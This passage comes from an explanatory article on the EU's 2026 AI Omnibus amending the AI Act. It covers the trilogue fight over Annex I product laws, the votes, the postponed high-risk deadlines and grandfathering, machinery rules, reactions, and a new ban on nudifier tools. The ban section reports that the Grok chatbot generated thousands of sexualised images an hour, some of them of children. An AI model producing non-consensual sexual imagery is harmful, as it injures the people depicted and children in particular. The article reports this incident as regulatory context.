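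Neither the Council as a whole nor the Commission supported the change, Casovan reported in *Notes from the AI Governance Center*. Parliament's negotiators were also divided. Its two leads were Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), and Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the liberal Renew group. Kokalari said the Council had to show it was serious about cutting overlapping rules. McNamara accepted that overlaps were a problem but warned that moving AI rules into sectoral laws could be "deregulatory rather than simplifying". Brando Benifei, an Italian MEP, said the move would split one framework into "twelve separate compliance logics".

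The omnibus was mainly meant to give the standards committee more time, but Parliament's proposed change to the structure of the high-risk rules also risked delaying the standards further. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the CEN-CENELEC work on AI standards, hoped legislators would leave that structure alone, because changing it would invalidate some of the foundations his committee had spent years on.

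Manufacturers had a fair complaint where two laws required them to prove the same thing. But a product law can be strict about electrical safety or clinical testing and have no equivalent to the AI Act's requirements for training data and human oversight. Moving all 12 laws at once would have stopped those requirements from applying directly, even where the product law had no equivalent.

Negotiators met on 28 April for the last scheduled round of the trilogue and gave up after about 12 hours. Bracy cites a report that the talks broke down at around two in the morning over the move from Section A to Section B. Table.Media's *AI omnibus* (2026) adds that they also disagreed about the details of a ban on "nudifier" apps, which create sexual images of real people without their consent. The legal publisher Conventus Law pointed out that the delay itself was not in dispute by then. But the postponement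 was part of the same law, so without a deal on products the original date of 2 August 2026 would have still applied.

Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green MEP, blamed "a German EPP coup together with the far right". That oversimplifies Parliament's position, which nearly nine in ten of the MEPs who voted in March had supported. But they were voting on the whole text, and many may have wanted the delay more than the change to Annex I. Van Sparrentak also said that companies that "did their homework" faced chaos. This was a fair criticism, because three months before the start date they still did not know which law would apply.

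Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 7 May. Section A stayed, but where a product law has AI requirements similar to those of the AI Act, the Commission can limit how far the Act applies, according to the Council of the EU. The negotiators treated machinery separately, and Taylor Wessing's *The EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reported that the Commission was to specify the AI safeguards for it. Parliament therefore gained a way to remove overlaps case by case, and the Council kept medical devices, toys and lifts within the Act's general framework.

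### The final votes

The European Parliament announced that it had approved the agreement on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Support had fallen by 146 votes since the March vote, but opposition had grown by only 12, as most of the change was in abstentions.

The debate suggests that many of the abstentions came from MEPs who wanted to loosen the Act further. Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR), said his group would abstain because the law did too little to simplify the rules and support AI development. Pisonero Hernández reports in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* that Renew and two groups further to the right, Patriots for Europe and Europe of Sovereign Nations, also thought the simplification did not go far enough, although McNamara, a Renew member, had warned against deregulation.

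The Patriots moved to reject the agreement and lost by 468 votes to 135, with 51 abstentions. Although the group wanted lighter regulation, rejecting the agreement would have meant the high-risk rules started on 2 August unless the institutions found another deal in less than seven weeks.

The Greens and The Left, by contrast, argued that the EU had "yielded to blackmail" and had no need to reopen the AI Act, although they welcomed the ban on nudifier apps. They were the clearest opponents of the delay itself. Parliament as a whole never opposed the delay. Its March position contained the same dates it approved in June, and its main dispute with the Council was over industrial products.

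The Council adopted the law on 29 June at a meeting of employment and social affairs ministers in Luxembourg, five days after the member states' ambassadors had cleared it (Council of the EU, *Voting result*, 2026).

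## What the adopted law changed and how it has been received

The presidents of Parliament and the Council signed the law on 8 July 2026, and the Official Journal published it on 24 July. An EU law normally takes effect 20 days after publication. That would have been 13 August, after the high-risk rules were due to start, so the legislators shortened the wait to three days.

### The new dates

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved four deadlines in the AI Act.

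| Obligation | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk rules for Annex III systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for Annex I systems | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Each member state has at least one AI "sandbox" running | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Machine-readable marking of output by generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

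A sandbox is a scheme in which a company develops and tests an AI system under an authority's supervision before selling it. The marking duty requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to make the output detectable as artificial. The Commission had wanted to give existing systems until 2 February 2027 (Mayer Brown, 2026), but the legislators cut the extra time from six months to four. Systems launched on or after 2 August 2026 got no extra time.

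Much of the Act kept its original timetable. The bans that took effect in February 2025 and the duties of general-purpose model providers, in force since August 2025, continued to apply. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the providers' duties, including by demanding access to the most advanced models. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff for this work, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

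The other transparency duties in Article 50 started that day. For example, chatbots must make clear to people that they are dealing with a machine, and professional users must disclose deepfakes. The law firm Paul Weiss advised companies that run chatbots to make these duties a priority. The Commission published its guidelines on the duties on 20 July, only 13 days before they began.

### Which systems escape the high-risk rules

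The law postpones the rules for Annex III systems by 16 months, but under the grace period in Article 111(2), a system launched during those months can stay exempt long after they end.

If one company sells the first copy of a CV-screening tool to a private recruiter on 1 November 2027 and a competitor launches a similar tool on 10 January 2028, only the competitor must meet the high-risk requirements, and it must meet all of them before its first sale. The first company can keep selling identical copies in 2028 or 2032 without meeting them, because the exemption depends on when the first unit went on the market. The exemption covers "operators", which includes deployers, so recruiters who use the older tool are also exempt from the Act's duties for users of high-risk systems. Data protection and anti-discrimination law still apply to both tools.

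In 2029 the first company replaces the tool's ranking model with one that also scores video interviews. That is very probably a significant change in design, so the company must now comply in full and carry out a conformity assessment.

Both tools would have had to comply under the old cut-off of 2 August 2026. The delay extends the exemption to all Annex III systems first sold between that date and 1 December 2027. The cut-off for Annex I systems moved even further. The 2024 text used 2 August 2026 for all high-risk systems, although the Annex I rules were to start a year later. The new text ties the cut-off to the date the rules apply, presumably 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The exemption can therefore cover two more years of new Annex I products, even though the rules for them start only one year later than planned.

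The exemption's effect depends on how often companies redesign their products. AI software changes quickly, so many exempt tools will probably lose the exemption within a few years. But it also gives companies a reason to delay major improvements. The amended article does not define a "significant" change, and the recitals do little to clarify the term, since one passage refers to a design that "remains unchanged" and another to "any significant change".

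Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030, which the legislators kept. If the first company had designed its tool for town councils, both the company and the councils would have to comply by then, even if the tool never changed. Because the other dates were postponed and this one was not, older public-sector systems have a shorter transition than before.

### Duties that the negotiators softened or restored

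On several points the final law lies between the 2024 text and the Commission's proposal. For example, the Commission wanted to abolish the public register of Annex III systems that providers judge not to be high-risk. Providers must still register these systems, but they no longer have to summarize their reasons or list the countries where they sell the system. A jobseeker can therefore find out that a CV tool exists and which exemption its maker claims, but not why the maker thinks the exemption applies.

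AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, which summarises a joint analysis by nine civil society organisations, describes the original plan as one of the Commission's worst. It says the shorter entries will still make it harder for researchers and the people affected to check whether providers classify their systems correctly. That seems right, because the deleted summary was the part of the entry that outsiders could have challenged most easily.

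The 2024 text also required companies that provide or deploy AI to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff understood it well enough, which the Act calls "AI literacy". The European Commission had proposed that it and the member states merely encourage companies to do this. The final law keeps a weaker duty on companies, which must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. A recruiter that offers suitable training on its CV tool would presumably comply even if some employees learned little from it.

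The wider permission to use sensitive data against bias allows a company to process data such as ethnicity or health only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The company must restrict and document access, keep the data from other parties, and delete it once it has corrected the bias. The permission already applies, so the maker of a CV tool can look for ethnic bias now, well before the high-risk rules require it to. AlgorithmWatch worries that such exceptions will make sensitive data a normal part of AI development. The conditions as written are strict enough to answer much of that concern, but a company decides, at least at first, whether it meets them.

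Parliament and the Council accepted most of the relief that the Commission had proposed for smaller companies. Several privileges of small and medium-sized enterprises now extend to "small mid-caps", companies that are too large for that category but have fewer than 750 employees. Both groups can use a simplified form for their technical documentation. For most breaches, though not for prohibited practices, the maximum fine for a small mid-cap is now the lower of a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover, while for a large company it is the higher. Small and medium-sized firms with no partner or linked companies can also set up a simpler quality management system, which previously only firms with fewer than ten employees could do.

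The law gave the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, sole authority over AI systems built on these models when the same company or group develops both the model and the system. The Office is also now responsible for AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. It would supervise a hiring assistant that a large developer built on its own model, while a national authority would supervise the same product if a start-up built it on another company's model.

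The proposal left AI in regulated products to national authorities, and the negotiators added further exceptions for critical infrastructure, law enforcement, border control, financial institutions and the courts. Within its remit, the AI Office can inspect premises, order companies to give it access to their systems, and impose fines. The law also requires the office to have "adequate resources", but leaves the amount to the EU's budget procedure.

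### AI in machinery and other products

The negotiators refused to move all 12 product laws out of the Act's direct reach and moved only the Machinery Regulation. They also changed the definition of a "safety component", which determines whether AI inside a product is high-risk.

A component now has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI used solely for convenience, efficiency, automation or quality control, with no bearing on safety, does not count. But a system whose failure would endanger health and safety counts however its manufacturer describes it. A product also avoids high-risk status if it needs an outside assessment only for something unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. These changes mainly remove borderline cases from the high-risk category.

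The law moved machinery from Section A to Section B of Annex I, so most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to AI safety components in machines. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Claes-Mikael Ståhl and Giulio Romani (2026), two leaders of the European Trade Union Confederation, illustrate the danger with an example. They imagine a forklift truck that uses AI to detect an imminent collision and apply the emergency brake. When one of the driver's colleagues walks into the truck's path, the AI does not detect anyone, and the driver has to brake by hand. The truck gives no explanation, and there is no record from which the driver or a safety representative could tell whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at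 fault.

The AI Act's requirements for data quality, logging and accuracy address these failures. Ståhl and Romani point out that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations yet, and that nobody knows how fully the Commission will carry over the AI Act's requirements. They also fear that narrowing the definition of "safety component" further could exclude AI-supported braking.

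The law addresses much of this. The brake in their example clearly remains a safety component, since its purpose is to prevent injury. The Commission must reproduce the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight and cybersecurity, and its rules on quality management, keeping logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. It must also ensure a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. The deadline is the day the AI Act's rules start for other Annex I products, so if the Commission meets it, machinery will not lag behind lifts or medical devices. In the meantime, manufacturers can follow the AI Act's standards.

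Two weaknesses remain. If the Commission is late, the AI Act's requirements will not apply to machinery automatically, as they would have under Section A, and it has already missed its deadline for the guidelines on high-risk systems. The list of rules the Commission must carry over also omits Article 26, which requires employers who deploy a high-risk system to assign trained people to oversee it and to inform workers before using it on them. General workplace safety law still binds these employers, but the unions have good reason to ask who will take over the AI-specific duties.

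AlgorithmWatch raises the broader concern that AI in machinery can also affect the pace of work, how tasks are allocated and how staff are monitored. The machinery change removes less protection in these areas than it might seem to, because it does not affect Annex III. That annex classes software as high-risk if it allocates tasks based on workers' behaviour or monitors and evaluates their performance.

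For the 11 laws left in Section A, the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where a product law already gives equal or better protection, and to limit the corresponding duties under the AI Act. If the medical device rules already required an equivalent risk management process, the maker of an AI diagnostic tool might not have to follow the AI Act's version as well. The Commission may not reduce the overall level of protection, and either Parliament or the Council can block its decision. The Commission must also publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on combining the two sets of procedures. If it keeps to this timetable, manufacturers should know which duties they can drop about a year before the rules start to apply to them.

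### The ban on sexual deepfake tools

Parliament and the Council added a ban on "nudifier" tools to the omnibus, although the Commission's proposal had contained no new bans. The ban grew out of a scandal over Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X. Euronews reported that by early January 2026 Grok was producing about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, dozens of which involved children. The Commission opened an investigation and X introduced restrictions. According to MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026), 57 MEPs from the centre-right to the far left asked the Commission on 15 January for a ban under the AI Act.

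The ban covers AI that creates realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. It also covers AI that produces child sexual abuse material. It does not cover cartoonish depictions or pictures of a real person in a bikini that reveal no intimate parts, though people find some of these images degrading.

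A provider breaks the rule if it sells a system intended to make such material, such as an app advertised as a way to undress people in photographs. A general image generator like Grok has no such purpose, so a different test applies. Its provider is liable if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get the forbidden result without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. These might include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse, checking its output and acting on reports of abuse. A single image that gets through despite good safeguards would therefore not normally make the generator illegal, but a provider that ignored repeated reports would probably be liable. The test also takes account of how a provider releases its system, which matters for open-source developers because they cannot withdraw copies that others have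 downloaded.

Deployers break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making the material. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes purely personal use, so a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate would be dealt with under criminal law. The ban mainly affects the companies that supply the tools.

The ban on AI apps that create sexual images without consent took effect on 2 December 2026, giving providers a little over four months from the law's entry into force to comply. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission was still consulting on draft guidelines when the ban took effect, with comments open until 8 January 2027, according to *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (Techkoll, 2026). Providers of image generators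 therefore have to judge which safeguards are "adequate" without final guidance, much as makers of high-risk systems would have had to in August.

### Reactions and calls for further change

The law satisfied few of the people who had fought over it. In July, Stan (2026) reported in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that industry thought the wider simplification drive was too slow, while digital rights groups thought it went too far.

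Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who considers the AI Act too demanding, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026). She praised the deepfake ban for fixing a specific problem but argued that the Act's main faults are in its design, which a delay does not fix. The standards have to work across fields as different as healthcare and policing, so one that suits hospitals may be nearly useless to the police. Combined assessments under the AI Act and product law will save effort only if there are enough qualified notified bodies, which are scarce. She also doubted that sandboxes would attract many companies, because participants who act in good faith avoid administrative fines but remain liable for any harm and get little else in return.

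AlgorithmWatch concluded nearly the opposite, that the deal "goes far beyond technical changes". Both descriptions fit parts of the law. The maker of a CV tool faces almost the same requirements as before, only later, which supports Raposo. For a forklift manufacturer, the AI requirements now have a different legal basis and have not yet been written. AlgorithmWatch also warned that companies may come to treat the period before a law applies as a "second chance to weaken rules they dislike". The omnibus gives them some reason to, because the campaign for a delay also won substantive changes.

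Business leaders have continued to ask for simpler rules. On 15 October 2026, a coalition of 59 leaders from science, technology and business published an open letter, The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026). The first of its five priorities is "Simplification over Suffocation", though the letter links its urgency to the negotiations over the EU's 2028–2034 budget.

A civil society appeal in November asked for full enforcement of the AI Act's rules for the most advanced AI models, which the omnibus had not delayed. The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain wrote it with two MEPs and researchers including Stuart Russell. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, they wanted the Commission to follow up its requests for information with evaluations and, where necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to check developers'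 claims, because the most demanding duties rely on what developers declare. The Commission has begun to use its powers, and has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents.

The high-risk rules could be revised again. In February 2026, Digital Watch's *EU faces renewed pressure to ease industrial AI rules* reported that the EPP wanted a lighter regime for all industrial sectors and that Renew favoured broad exemptions for AI sold between businesses. Policymakers expected these ideas to return in the Digital Fitness Check, the Commission's review of how the EU's technology laws work together. The review could lead to new proposals, but there appears to be no formal plan yet to postpone the rules again.

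For now the Commission is preparing for the new date. In November it published a draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment, which public bodies and some private deployers must complete before they use certain Annex III systems. Uuk reports that this requirement starts on 2 December 2027 and that the Commission is taking comments on the template until 15 January 2027.
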